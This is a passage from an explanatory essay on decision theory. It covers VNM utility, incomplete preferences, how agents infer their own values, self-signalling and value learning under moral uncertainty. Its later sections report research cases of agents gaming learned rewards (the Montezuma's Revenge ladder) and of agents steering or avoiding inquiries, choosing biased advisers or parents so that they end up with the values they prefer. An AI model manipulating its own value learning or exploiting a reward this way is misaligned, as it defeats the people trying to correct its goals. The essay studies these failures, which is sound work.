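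We could try to preserve independence by adding "health had its chance" to the description of the outcome, as with regret in Allais's example. But if Noor says her rule is about how to treat lotteries, it is more natural to say that she rejects the axiom. She would also rather toss a coin between 100 units of health alone and 100 units of art alone than have either for certain. The coin toss is worth √(50 × 50) = 50 to her, and each certain outcome is worth nothing. No VNM utility function can rank a lottery above both of its prizes.

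If Noor stands by this rule, she has a complete endorsed ranking of lotteries but no endorsed utility function. Grants that fit a fixed weight of 0.5 would still sometimes conflict with her values. For example, she would be indifferent between the coin toss and either certain outcome, even though the coin toss is much better by her rule.

### Other things a mind could become

On one view, these are only temporary stages, and a clever enough mind would end up maximising one fixed utility function. The forum post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests that there may be other stable ways for a mind to develop. An agent may get better at following whichever model it tries to follow, whether that is expected utility maximisation or something else.

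The post's main example is an economy, which becomes more capable without having a fixed utility function. The post borrows from Garrabrant to explain how an economy can violate independence. Traders who care a great deal about a possible flood spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence over what happens if there is no flood. Adding a chance of a flood therefore changes the economy's preferences about what happens without one. The post offers the economy only as a possible example, because its author doesn't know how an economy would protect itself against thieves and invaders. But the author also doesn't know how an expected utility maximiser would stop parts of its own machinery from taking up new goals.

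Some commenters defend the usual view with money pumps. Others reply that losing money in a circle of trades is a mistake only for someone who cares about what they end up with. A diner who keeps paying to exchange one dish for another may enjoy sending the waiter back to the kitchen. If that enjoyment counts as part of the outcome, the diner's preferences are no longer circular, just as counting shame removed the circle for the man who preferred home to Rome.

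Another commenter compares choosing values to designing a vase. A designer may not know how much strength she would give up for lightness until she has handled several vases, each best by a different measure. If she had to set an exact trade-off at the start, she would be guessing. Noor might likewise need to fund some clinics and theatres before she can narrow her range, and she might never narrow it to a single number.

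A mind with unranked options or a geometric rule might eventually give them up, but the money-pump arguments don't show that it must, because they depend on further assumptions that Thornley and Garrabrant reject.

### When the endorsed function is a range

Suppose Noor keeps her range from 0.3 to 0.6 and her grants reveal a weight of 0.5. The grants are then consistent with the values she endorses. If she had endorsed a single weight of 0.45, the same grants would have shown a small gap between her revealed and endorsed weights.

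If her grants reveal a weight of 0.8 on health, her utility function differs from the values she endorses. At that weight, she funds a clinic that produces 30 units of health over a theatre that produces 60 units of art, because the clinic scores 24 and the theatre 12. But the theatre scores higher at every weight she endorses, by 24 to 18 at a weight of 0.6 and by 42 to 9 at a weight of 0.3. By choosing the clinic, she loses between 6 and 33 units of endorsed value, and her values don't determine the loss more precisely.

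We can write E for the set of utility functions she endorses and u for the one that fits her choices. There is a gap if u differs from every member of E by more than a change of zero and unit. When E has only one member, this is the same test as before.

Suppose instead that she endorses 0.3 by one route of reflection and 0.6 by another, and would reject every weight in between. Then 0.5 is not in the set. But a plan's score at 0.5 is one third of its score at 0.3 plus two thirds of its score at 0.6, so grants made at 0.5 never favour a plan that scores lower at both endorsed weights.

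If Noor could answer every criticism by adding another weight to her range, there could never be a gap between her grants and her values. So she should fix the range before she looks at her grants. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to measure how incomplete someone's preferences are and to give people an incentive to reveal this truthfully. These methods could help estimate Noor's range, though she might still be unsure whether it ends at 0.58 or 0.62.

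Even when someone endorses more than one utility function, a choice conflicts with their values if every function they endorse ranks another available option higher. If the functions rank the options differently, we can't say the choice was wrong by the person's own standards. Suppose Tomas gives smoking a utility of 0 and going without a utility of 1, and endorses every utility for gum between 0.4 and 0.7. He acts against his values if he smokes when he could have gone without, but not if he walks to the kiosk instead of the shop that sells gum, because the kiosk is the better choice under some of the utilities he endorses.

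## How could the agent find out what its choices maximise?

To check whether her grants match her values, Noor has to know what her grants maximise as well as what she endorses. The examples so far have stated each agent's VNM utility function, but real agents have to discover theirs, and they may be wrong about what they would choose.

An agent can most easily find out what its choices maximise if it obeys the axioms and knows the probabilities in every gamble. Its choices then determine its utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, and it can measure the function by a fixed procedure.

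### Fifty-six choices

We found earlier that Ines, the nurse, is indifferent between the hospital and a gamble with a 70% chance of the hospice and a 30% chance of the clinic. Someone who didn't know the 70% figure could find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

| Chance of the hospice | Ines chooses | Range left for the hospital's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hospital | 0.5 to 1 |
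| 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | Hospital | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | Hospital | 0.6875 to 0.75 |
| 0.7188 | Gamble | 0.6875 to 0.7188 |
| 0.7031 | Gamble | 0.6875 to 0.7031 |
| 0.6953 | Hospital | 0.6953 to 0.7031 |

After seven choices, the range is 1/2⁷ = 1/128 wide. If Ines had ten possible jobs, the best and worst would be the anchors, with utilities of 1 and 0. Placing the other eight would take 8 × 7 = 56 choices. She could find the anchors with at most 13 more choices by comparing the jobs in five pairs, then finding the best of the five winners and the worst of the five losers.

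She can discover a large gap with less precision than this. If she endorses a utility of 0.5 for the hospital, her third choice already shows that her VNM utility for it is at least 0.625. She can also test the result on new lotteries. For example, she should be indifferent between an even chance of the hospice or the hospital and an 85% chance of the hospice. If her choices clearly contradict such predictions, she violates an axiom and has no VNM utility function.

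Ines can't take 56 jobs, but she could make all 56 choices knowing that a random draw will decide which one counts. By the independence axiom, she should then make each choice as if it were the only one. She mustn't know how the procedure works, because the next gamble gets better each time she keeps the hospital job, and she might turn down gambles she likes so that she gets better offers.

The procedure also assumes that Ines has thought through everything she knows. MacIver's *Order dependence in preference elicitation* describes someone who can choose either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if 1000 logical formulas can all be true together. Working this out could take far too long, so he takes the $100. But suppose he is first offered a bet that pays $200 if one particular assignment of true and false makes all the formulas true. He can easily check this, and he finds that it does. If he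 is then given the original choice, he takes the bet. The order of the questions has changed his answer, although the formulas and his liking for money are the same.

### Asking oneself

Suppose Ines's choices give the hospital a utility of 0.7, but she believes they give it 0.5. She goes through the procedure in her head. She believes she would take any gamble with more than a 50% chance of the hospice, so she imagines taking them all. After seven questions, she concludes that the hospital's utility is between 0.5 and 0.508. Her answers came from her beliefs about herself, so despite the narrow range she has learned nothing about her actual choices.

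She couldn't detect this from her answers, because the function she believes in is itself a utility function, so answers based on it satisfy all the axioms. If she repeated the exercise with ten jobs, she would get 56 consistent answers, which might look like strong confirmation. The rescue planner who had only ever sent boats would make the same mistake if she asked herself about the helicopter.

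Imagining a choice can sometimes engage the process that governs real choices. If Ines pictures the phone call telling her she has lost the hospital job, she may feel the dread that would make her turn down the gamble. She can't easily tell, though, whether an answer came from that process or from her picture of herself. Experiments can measure how accurate people's self-reports are, but Ines can't check her own accuracy by asking herself more questions.

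The agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on what it believes about itself. This evidence could come from its real choices, a faithful simulation of how it chooses, or an inspection of the mechanism that produces its choices.

### Real choices, simulation and inspection

Real choices are the most direct evidence, but an offer can change what the agent believes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of offering someone a choice between peace in Syria and a lottery whose prizes are peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. Anyone who took this offer seriously would have to revise many beliefs about the world. Their choice would therefore show how they rank the options after hearing the offer, which may differ from how they ranked them before.

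An agent's choices also show only what it does in the circumstances it has already faced. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how well an observer can predict an agent that maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its usual patients. Its doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the world fit everything the doctors have seen. In one, treatment A succeeds in 20% of these new patients and treatment B in 80%; in the other, A succeeds in 80% and B in 40%. The doctors can't tell which model the AI uses, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

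An agent that knows only its own past choices and their results is in the same position as the doctors. It may do better if it can also examine its beliefs.

A program might try to find out what it would choose by running a copy of itself. The copy would have to believe that the choice was real, since it might choose differently if it knew that nothing was at stake. The program also can't finish a full simulation of a decision before making it. If a decision takes a million steps and includes a step-by-step simulation of itself, the simulation alone takes at least a million steps, which leaves none for acting on the result. No shortcut can always work either. If a program could always predict its own choice, we could add an instruction to do the opposite of whatever it predicted, and the prediction would be wrong.

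These arguments don't rule out a program simulating a choice it isn't currently making, provided the simulated choice doesn't require a further simulation of itself. A program could therefore simulate its choices in the 56 gambles one by one, but each simulation would generally take about as long as making the choice for real. A separate, faster computer could also run the program and report what it chose.

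Sometimes inspecting the mechanism is enough, as when the housing charity's directors could read the scoring rule in the contractor's software. But many mechanisms contain no such rule. A program might follow a list of instructions, such as "keep the hospital unless the chance of the hospice is above 70%". A neural network's choices come from the combined effect of many numerical weights, none of which has to be the utility of an outcome. Even when a program stores scores, we have to know how it combines them, as with the program that compared geometric means. In all these cases, we have to work out what the mechanism would choose before we can find its VNM utility function.

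Inspection can also reveal goals that a choice leaves uncertain. In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house that only one possible hand can beat, and she calls even though Bob is betting very confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand.

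If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low. This works only if we know what the program's variables represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might hold some other quantity, and the states of a human brain have no labels.

### Unknown probabilities

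So far Ines has known the chances in every gamble. In most real decisions, people have to estimate the chances themselves, which makes it harder to infer their utilities.

Suppose Noor's foundation would give up at most 10 units of value to protect a theatre from a flood that would destroy it. She may think that the chance of a flood is 0.1 and the theatre is worth 100 units, or that the chance is 0.2 and the theatre is worth 50. Both give an expected loss of 10, so we can't tell from the amount she would give up how much she values the theatre.

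The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives a larger example. Two billionaires, April and Autumn, both think that research on AI alignment has a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Because this is only 100,000 lives on average, both give to a malaria charity instead. April then comes to think that the research has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still thinks the chance is 0.001%, but a moral argument persuades her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now expect the research to do as much good as saving a billion lives, and both switch their donations to it. Their donations are identical, although only Autumn's values have changed.

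A related problem arises when an agent misremembers its results. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares a biased agent, which records its rewards wrongly, with an unbiased one in a different environment. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the biased agent remembers half of its failures as successes. It then learns from a 75% success rate, as an unbiased agent would if the option really succeeded 75% of the time. Someone who sees only their choices can't tell the two agents apart. A biased agent could discover its mistake by comparing its memories with a reliable record of the results.

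Inferring an agent's utility function is harder when its choices also depend on how much it cares about the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from sequences of decisions. If an agent can face three situations, with two possible actions in each, three independent probabilities fully describe its behaviour. Rawat and Rust count 22 unknown numbers in its rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future, so researchers have to make further assumptions to infer them. For example, if we assume that professional tennis players want to win the game, we can use the direction of their serves to infer what they believe about their chances.

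New evidence can help separate probabilities from utilities. Suppose Noor hears a weather forecast that is twice as likely if a flood is coming as if it isn't. Her odds of a flood should then double. If she started with a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 100, the probability rises to 2/11 and she will now pay up to 18.2. If she started with 0.2 and 50, it rises to 1/3 and she will pay up to 16.7. But we can interpret her reaction only if we know how strong she thinks the evidence is.

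*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains Frank Ramsey's method, which uses only preferences. We look for a proposition that Noor doesn't care about, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose she is indifferent between "a large donation if it is even and a small one if it is odd" and the same offer with the donations swapped. Since she prefers large donations, she must think even and odd are equally likely. We can then use the proposition like a fair coin to measure her utilities.

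Once we have the utilities, we can find her probability for the flood. Suppose small, medium and large donations have utilities of 0, 0.1 and 1. If she is indifferent between a medium donation for certain and a gamble that gives her a large one if there is a flood and a small one otherwise, her probability for the flood is 0.1. Losing the theatre would therefore reduce her utility by 100.

This assumes that a donation is worth the same to her whether or not there is a flood. If a large donation is worth twice as much when there is damage to repair, the same choices fit a probability of 0.05 and a loss of 200. Further bets can't show which probability and loss are hers if the value of every prize may depend on whether there is a flood. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Someone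 who thinks that floods are rare and theatres precious is in a different state of mind from someone who thinks the reverse, even if they buy the same flood barrier. A strict behaviourist would deny that their states of mind differ. Noor can at least ask herself how likely she thinks a flood is, though her answer could be mistaken too.

### Means and ends

An agent can also know what it chose but misunderstand why. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

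Alice could misread her own choices in the same way. After years of eating vegetables, she might conclude that she values them for their own sake. Her mistake would not affect her choices between meals with their usual consequences, but it would matter if someone offered her a pill with the same health benefits.

Marklund and colleagues use an agent that moves between three situations to show how serious such mistakes can be. Waiting gives a reward of 0 per step, preparing gives −1 and reaching the goal gives 20. When the agent tries to leave the waiting situation, it needs 15 steps on average to succeed. It can then keep preparing for as long as it likes or move on to the goal, after which it has to wait again. The best policy is to prepare for one step and then move on to the goal. Each cycle then takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step.

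Suppose we try to learn the rewards from a person's choices between single moves. The person judges each move by everything likely to follow, so preparing looks almost as good as reaching the goal. Relative to waiting, preparing is worth about 16.8 and reaching the goal 18.9. A standard method of reward learning assumes the person compares immediate rewards. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the situations, this method recovers these long-run values instead of the rewards. An agent that maximised what the method learned would prepare forever, because preparing seems to earn 16.8 per step and the full cycle only about 2.1. Under the person's actual rewards, it would earn −1 per step, the worst possible result.

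Researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward was high, instead of finishing the level.

We can often separate means from ends by changing what actions lead to. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour in one environment fits many reward functions. For example, we can add a bonus for arriving in each situation and an equal penalty for leaving it, adjusted for the agent's discounting, without changing which actions are best. If the consequences of the actions change, the bonuses and penalties may no longer cancel, so the reward functions can imply different behaviour. Rawat and Rust report a proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different consequences can determine the rewards up to a constant.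 Alice's second environment could be one where she has the pill. She would have to make real choices there, because by imagining them she would again learn only what she believes about herself.

Alice confuses means with ends when she describes an outcome only as "vegetables" and treats its utility as a measure of how much she cares about vegetables themselves. This confusion doesn't arise with a VNM utility function for complete outcomes, because "vegetables and good health" and "vegetables and poor health" count as different outcomes.

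### Goals and errors

The proof about two environments assumes that the agent chooses well by its own standards. If the agent might make systematic mistakes, observing it in more environments may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann show why by splitting behaviour, as in Marek's case, into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) fits the agent's behaviour whenever p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy.

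Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because we can choose a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. The paper describes three simple pairs that fit every policy.

- An indifferent planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action that π requires and 0 for any other.
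- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the action that π requires and 0 for any other.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any pair that fits the agent, we can compute the agent's policy by applying the planner to the rewards, then construct any of the three pairs above from that policy. Both steps need only a few lines of code, so each of the three pairs is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

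The explanation we would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases as well as their goals. For example, in one experiment people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. An accurate explanation would have to include the size of this effect for different goods and people. The paper presents this part of its argument as a conjecture. It also acknowledges that complexity depends on the programming language, since we could design one in which the reasonable explanation was very short. But it argues that similar problems arise for measures of complexity that include running time.

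Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R fit an agent's behaviour, then −R fits equally well when paired with a planner that reverses the sign of the rewards it is given and then acts as p would. The new pair is almost as simple as the original.

For example, Tomas, the smoker, makes choices that fit u, which ranks smoking highest, but he endorses v = 1 − u. His choices are consistent with wanting what u favours and pursuing it competently, but also with wanting what v favours and always picking the option with the lowest expected v.

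When Tomas says he wishes he didn't smoke, or throws his cigarettes away, that is also behaviour. To treat it as evidence of his values, we have to assume that people usually mean what they say and that throwing cigarettes away is an attempt to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they think people share many of them, which is why we often agree about what someone else wants. These assumptions are reasonable, but we can't derive them from behaviour alone. Tomas's own assessment can't replace them all either, because people's judgements of their values and their rationality vary with things like question order.

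If Tomas obeys the axioms and knows the probabilities, he can still use the standard gamble to find that his VNM utility function is u. But he can't learn from his choices alone whether u represents what he wants or only how he chooses.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

In a 1972 essay on his self-perception theory, the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that when our feelings are weak or ambiguous, we work out our attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at what we do and the circumstances in which we do it. For example, someone who isn't sure whether he likes brown bread may conclude that he does because he is always eating it.

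Bem applied the theory to an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, published in 1959. Participants spent an hour on very dull tasks, then received either $1 or $20 for telling the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the tasks more highly than those who received $20. Festinger explained this as a way of reducing the discomfort of having said something they didn't believe. In Bem's view, participants asked themselves why they had praised the tasks. Unlike $20, $1 wasn't an obvious reason, so those who received it concluded that they must have enjoyed the tasks.

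If Bem was right, the participants came to believe something false about themselves, because they underestimated how much the experimenter had influenced them. Marek could make a similar mistake. If he has forgotten how hard it is to refuse his supervisor, he may conclude from his payslips that he values money above rest.

The wish to learn something good about oneself can also change the choice. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec modelled this effect and called it self-signalling. In their model, a person's choices depend on a trait the person can't observe directly. Each option has its ordinary utility plus a diagnostic utility, which is the value of what choosing it would suggest about the trait.

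Suppose Ines's utility for the hospital is 0.7, but she doesn't know this and thinks that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She admires boldness, so she hopes it is low. Someone then offers her a real choice between the hospital and a 60% chance of the hospice. If she takes the gamble, she will infer that the hospital's utility is below 0.6, with an average of 0.3. If she keeps the hospital, she will infer that it is above 0.6, with an average of 0.8. Taking the gamble therefore lowers her estimate by 0.5 compared with keeping the hospital. If she values a lower estimate at 0.3 per unit, this adds 0.15 to the gamble's value, raising it from 0.6 to 0.75. She therefore takes a gamble that she would otherwise have refused, and wrongly concludes that the hospital's utility is below 0.6.

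She might realise that she wants to look bold to herself and allow for it. She would then know that she takes the gamble whenever the hospital's utility is below 0.75, so she would infer that its utility averages 0.375 if she takes the gamble and 0.875 if she refuses. This corrects her inference, but the two averages still differ by 0.5. With these numbers, the good news still adds 0.15, so she still takes the gamble.

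This effect could seriously distort the halving procedure. If someone were just like Ines except that her utility for the hospital was 0.6, the extra 0.15 would make a 50% chance of the hospice worth 0.65 to her in the first choice, so she would take it. The procedure would then test only values below 0.5 and never reach 0.6.

An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, published in 1984, suggests that such motives can operate unnoticed. Participants held their arms in painfully cold water, exercised, and then put their arms in the water again. The experimenters told some of them that people with healthy hearts could bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Most participants lasted longer or less long the second time, whichever suggested a healthy heart, and most of them denied having tried to.

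If Ines's choices respond partly to good news about herself, that news belongs in the description of the outcomes, like the pleasure of pleasing the supervisor in Marek's case, and her VNM utility function counts it. A test that leaves it out will give the wrong utility for the hospital and mispredict what she does when she isn't thinking about what her choices reveal about her.

Ines could avoid this problem by looking at choices she made before she became curious about herself, when she was less likely to be trying to prove anything. But nobody told her the odds for those choices, so she would have to work out what she believed at the time before she could infer what she wanted.

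## Would finding out change what the agent chooses?

Suppose Ines reviews her past decisions and discovers that they imply a utility of 0.7 for the hospital. She had always believed it was 0.5, and she still endorses 0.5. The next day someone offers her a 60% chance of the hospice in place of the hospital, an offer she would have turned down a day earlier.

One could argue that the discovery can't affect Ines's answer. A VNM utility function represents all of an agent's preferences, so it already covers her choices after the discovery. She maximised its expected value before she knew about it and will continue to do so.

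Whether this works depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are just the three jobs, a utility of 0.7 for the hospital implies that Ines refuses the gamble, but only if that number still fits her choices after the discovery. The axioms don't guarantee that it will, because they concern an agent's preferences at one time and allow those preferences to change later. If Ines takes the gamble, the hospital's utility is now 0.6 or less.

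To cover both days with one function, we have to include what Ines knows in the outcomes. Let the hospital have a utility of 0.7 when she doesn't know about her caution and 0.5 when she does, with the hospice at 1 and the clinic at 0 either way. This function fits her refusal before the discovery and her acceptance afterwards, so the discovery has changed her choice without changing her utility function.

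We could write down this function only because we already knew what she would do. If she had refused on both days, we would have put 0.7 in both places. For any agent's choices, there is some utility function that fits them, as we saw earlier and as Armstrong also remarks in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). But a function that we can fit to any response doesn't predict how an agent will respond to learning about itself. To predict that, we need to know how the agent's beliefs about itself affect its choices.

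### A machine that misjudges its later self

Suppose a machine ranks outcomes by the number of paper clips they contain, but its model of the world wrongly describes it as ranking them by the number of staples. The machine uses this description only to predict what it will do later, not to rank outcomes.

Today the machine can turn a coil of wire into 40 clips, or it can leave the wire until tomorrow, when a better tool will let it make either 100 clips or 100 staples. It expects its later self to make staples and no clips, so it makes the 40 clips now. If an engineer corrects the description first, the machine expects to make 100 clips tomorrow, so it waits and makes them.

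The machine ranks outcomes the same way before and after the correction, and only its forecast changes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from choices in games, distinguishes a utility function, which scores outcomes, from an action-value function, which gives the expected utility of taking an action now and playing well in the remaining rounds. Even when preferences stay fixed, an action's value can change with assumptions about what a partner will do or, in the clip machine's case, what the machine itself will do tomorrow.

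Even doubt about the description could change the machine's choice. If it thinks there is a probability p that its later self will make clips, leaving the wire is worth 100p clips, so it leaves the wire whenever p is above 0.4. It may also do better by finding out first. At p = 0.3, it would make the 40 clips now. If it could check first, it would have a 30% chance of learning that it can safely leave the wire and a 70% chance of learning that it should make the 40, for an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58. Checking is therefore worth up to 18 clips. This is ordinary factual information, and the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists exceptions to this result, including cases where the agent's own actions affect the facts it is uncertain about.

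If the machine keeps a record of what it does, it might soon correct the description without an engineer. The record would show that it made 40 clips, which a staple maximiser would not have done.

Suppose the machine can also form opinions about what is worth making, and on learning the truth it concludes that staples are better. It has discovered an existing gap between its opinions and its ranking. If its opinions don't affect its ranking, it will keep making clips. Whether it would rewrite the ranking if it could is a separate question.

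People can benefit from better forecasts of themselves too. Suppose Marek buys a $30 train ticket to the coast every week, expecting to refuse his Saturday shift, and then goes to work. Once he realizes from his payslips that he always accepts the shift, he stops buying the tickets. He still works every Saturday, but he saves $30 a week.

### An agent that defers to the facts about its values

Some agents treat a discovery about their values as a reason to choose differently. Suppose an agent wants to do whatever its endorsed values favour but isn't sure what those values are, and it considers two hypotheses about them. It is choosing between options A and B.

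| | Value if H1 is true (credence 0.6) | Value if H2 is true (credence 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |

The agent picks B. If it learns that H1 is true, it switches to A.

Before choosing, the agent can work out how much learning the truth is worth. If it knew the truth, it would choose A under H1 and B under H2, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. That is 2.4 more than it expects from choosing B now. The whole gain comes from the 60% chance of moving from 6 to 10, since under H2 it would have chosen B anyway. An ice-cream seller can use the same calculation to decide what to pay for a weather forecast, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose using it for moral questions in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They point out that on this calculation information is worth something only if it might change what the agent does.

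If H1 is true, the agent's choice of B conflicts with the values it endorses only because the agent lacks a fact, and it will choose differently once it learns that fact.

A fact can guide an agent's choice only if it doesn't depend on that choice. An agent that deferred to whatever its own choices maximise would get no guidance, because picking any option would be evidence that it should pick that option. It needs to defer to something else, such as what it would endorse after reflection or what its designers intended.

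London and Mohseni prove a related result about agents that clarify their values by looking at their options in more detail. Suppose Noor values a theatre grant at 10, then realises that the money could go to a touring company or a new building. She expects reflection to show that one is worth 14 and the other 6, but she can't yet tell which. If she approves the grant without thinking further, she gets 10 on average. If she thinks first, she can pick the one worth 14.

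According to their theorem, looking more closely at the option that currently seems best always has positive expected value if the agent's present valuation equals the average of the valuations it expects to have afterwards, and if it thinks the more detailed options might differ in value. If each round of reflection subtracts a fixed amount of value and the expected gains shrink from round to round, the agent should stop when the next expected gain would be smaller than that amount.

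The theorem is about agents who work out what their existing commitments imply. It gives Noor a reason to think before she signs, but it is less useful to Tomas, who already knows what he thinks of smoking.

### Why deference needs a common scale

To get 6.8 for option B, we added values from two different utility functions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows us to multiply either function by any positive number. If we multiply the H2 column by 0.1, A is still worth 0 under H2 and B is worth 0.8. The expected value of B falls to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.92, while A's remains 6, so the agent now picks A, even though the H2 function still represents the same preferences.

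Adding a constant to the H2 column would make no difference, because it would raise A and B equally. The unit does matter, because if we multiply the column by k, the agent picks B when k is above 0.75 and A when it is below. Each hypothesis describes how the agent should rank lotteries if that hypothesis is true, but not how much is at stake under H2 compared with H1.

The same problem arises for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Harry, who has some credence in an ordinary morality that gives an animal's welfare 1/10,000 of the weight of a human's, and some in a view that weights them equally. On ordinary morality, eating chicken scores 99 and eating a vegetarian meal scores 10. We can equalize the weights by raising the value of animals or by lowering the value of humans. If we raise animals, chicken scores −9,900 and the vegetarian meal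 10, so a 1% credence in the equality view is enough for Harry to choose the vegetarian meal. If we lower humans, the scores are −0.99 and 0.001, and he needs a credence of about 99% to choose it. MacAskill and colleagues treat these as two different theories, and Harry has to decide how plausible he finds each.

When there is no way to compare two theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend giving them equal influence by scaling their values to have the same variance. If A and B are the only options, the difference between them is then equally large under both hypotheses, so the agent picks A, which the more probable hypothesis favours. Now suppose we add an option C, worth −30 under H1 and 4 under H2. C is worse than B on both hypotheses, so the agent will never choose it. But C increases the variance under H1, so equalising the variances shrinks the difference between A and B under that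 hypothesis. The agent now picks B over A, although neither option has changed. MacAskill and colleagues discuss whether to equalise the variances over the available options or over all possible decisions. The second approach would avoid this reversal.

The agent can't solve the problem by averaging over its uncertainty about the scale either. Suppose it thinks one unit under H2 is equally likely to be worth half a unit or two units under H1. On average, a unit under H2 is then worth 1.25 units under H1. But the same reasoning makes a unit under H1 worth 1.25 units under H2, and they can't each be worth more than the other.

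We could get a scale from the agent's own preferences by asking how confident in H1 it would have to be to find A and B equally good. If the answer is 2/3, the numbers in the table already share a scale, because 2/3 × 4 = 1/3 × 8. If the answer is 1/6, we should multiply the H2 column by 0.1. The scale is then part of the utility function we infer from the agent's choices, and the agent may be mistaken about it or disapprove of it, as with any other part.

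An agent without a common scale could also leave A and B unranked, as Noor did with the clinics and theatres. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models people who choose with more than one utility function in mind. An observer has to infer several functions at once to learn from their choices.

London and Mohseni show that closer thought can make the scale irrelevant. Suppose option A turns out to have two versions, one worth 11 under H1 and 9 under H2, and the other worth 9 and −9. The two versions average 10 under H1 and 0 under H2, so A looked bad under H2 only because the agent had lumped them together. The first version is better than B under both hypotheses, whatever the scale. The agent might not find such an option, but it should give some probability to finding one unless it is already sure that none exists.

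### When the agent prefers one answer

The agent that wasn't sure of its values has a further problem if it can influence what it comes to believe. Suppose it judges results by whatever values it ends up believing it has. It will take A and score the result as 10 if it comes to believe H1, or take B and score the result as 8 if it comes to believe H2. It would therefore rather believe H1 and, if it can, will choose advisers who are certain to argue for it.

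An agent can also make the opposite mistake and judge every later choice by its present credences. After learning H1 it would take A, which it now values at 6. After learning H2 it would take B, which it now values at 6.8. An honest inquiry then seems to be worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 6.8 = 6.32, which is less than the 6.8 from choosing B now, so the agent refuses to learn the truth even when doing so takes no time or resources. The mistake is to assume that A would still have a 40% chance of being worthless after the agent had learned that H1 is true.

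| How the agent judges results | No inquiry | Honest inquiry | Inquiry certain to support H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present credences | 6.8 | 6.32 | 6 |
| By whatever it ends up believing | 6.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| By which hypothesis is true | 6.8 | 9.2 | 6 |

An agent that judges by its final beliefs would give up as much as 0.8 to replace an honest inquiry with a biased one. With the biased inquiry, it expects 10 but gets 6 on average, so it would have done better not to inquire.

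Armstrong illustrates both mistakes with an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or to kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer which is right. If it judges by its present credences, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5. If it judges by its final beliefs, it has no objection to asking when both answers are equally likely. But if it can predict that the programmer will choose cake, it doesn't ask, because asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying undecided lets it cause three deaths and count them as worth 1.5.

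*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a child will adopt whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 if banking is her goal, and being a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. If her mother would recommend banking and her father medicine, she asks her mother, even if doing so lowers her reward by 1 whichever career is right.

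They also trained agents on a version of the story set in a small grid, where each step took 0.1 off the score. In one experiment, the agent knew the mother would recommend banking. It could have gone straight to the money and scored 9.9, but it walked over to ask her first and scored 9.5. In another, both parents would have recommended medicine, and the agent avoided them and headed for the money. Since it had never asked, it still gave banking a probability of one half and put its own score at 4.9, though the answer its parents would have given makes the score −0.1.

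### Removing the incentive

Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Let P(u) be the probability the agent gives to u being the correct utility function. For every action a and every function u,

E[P(u) after a] = P(u).

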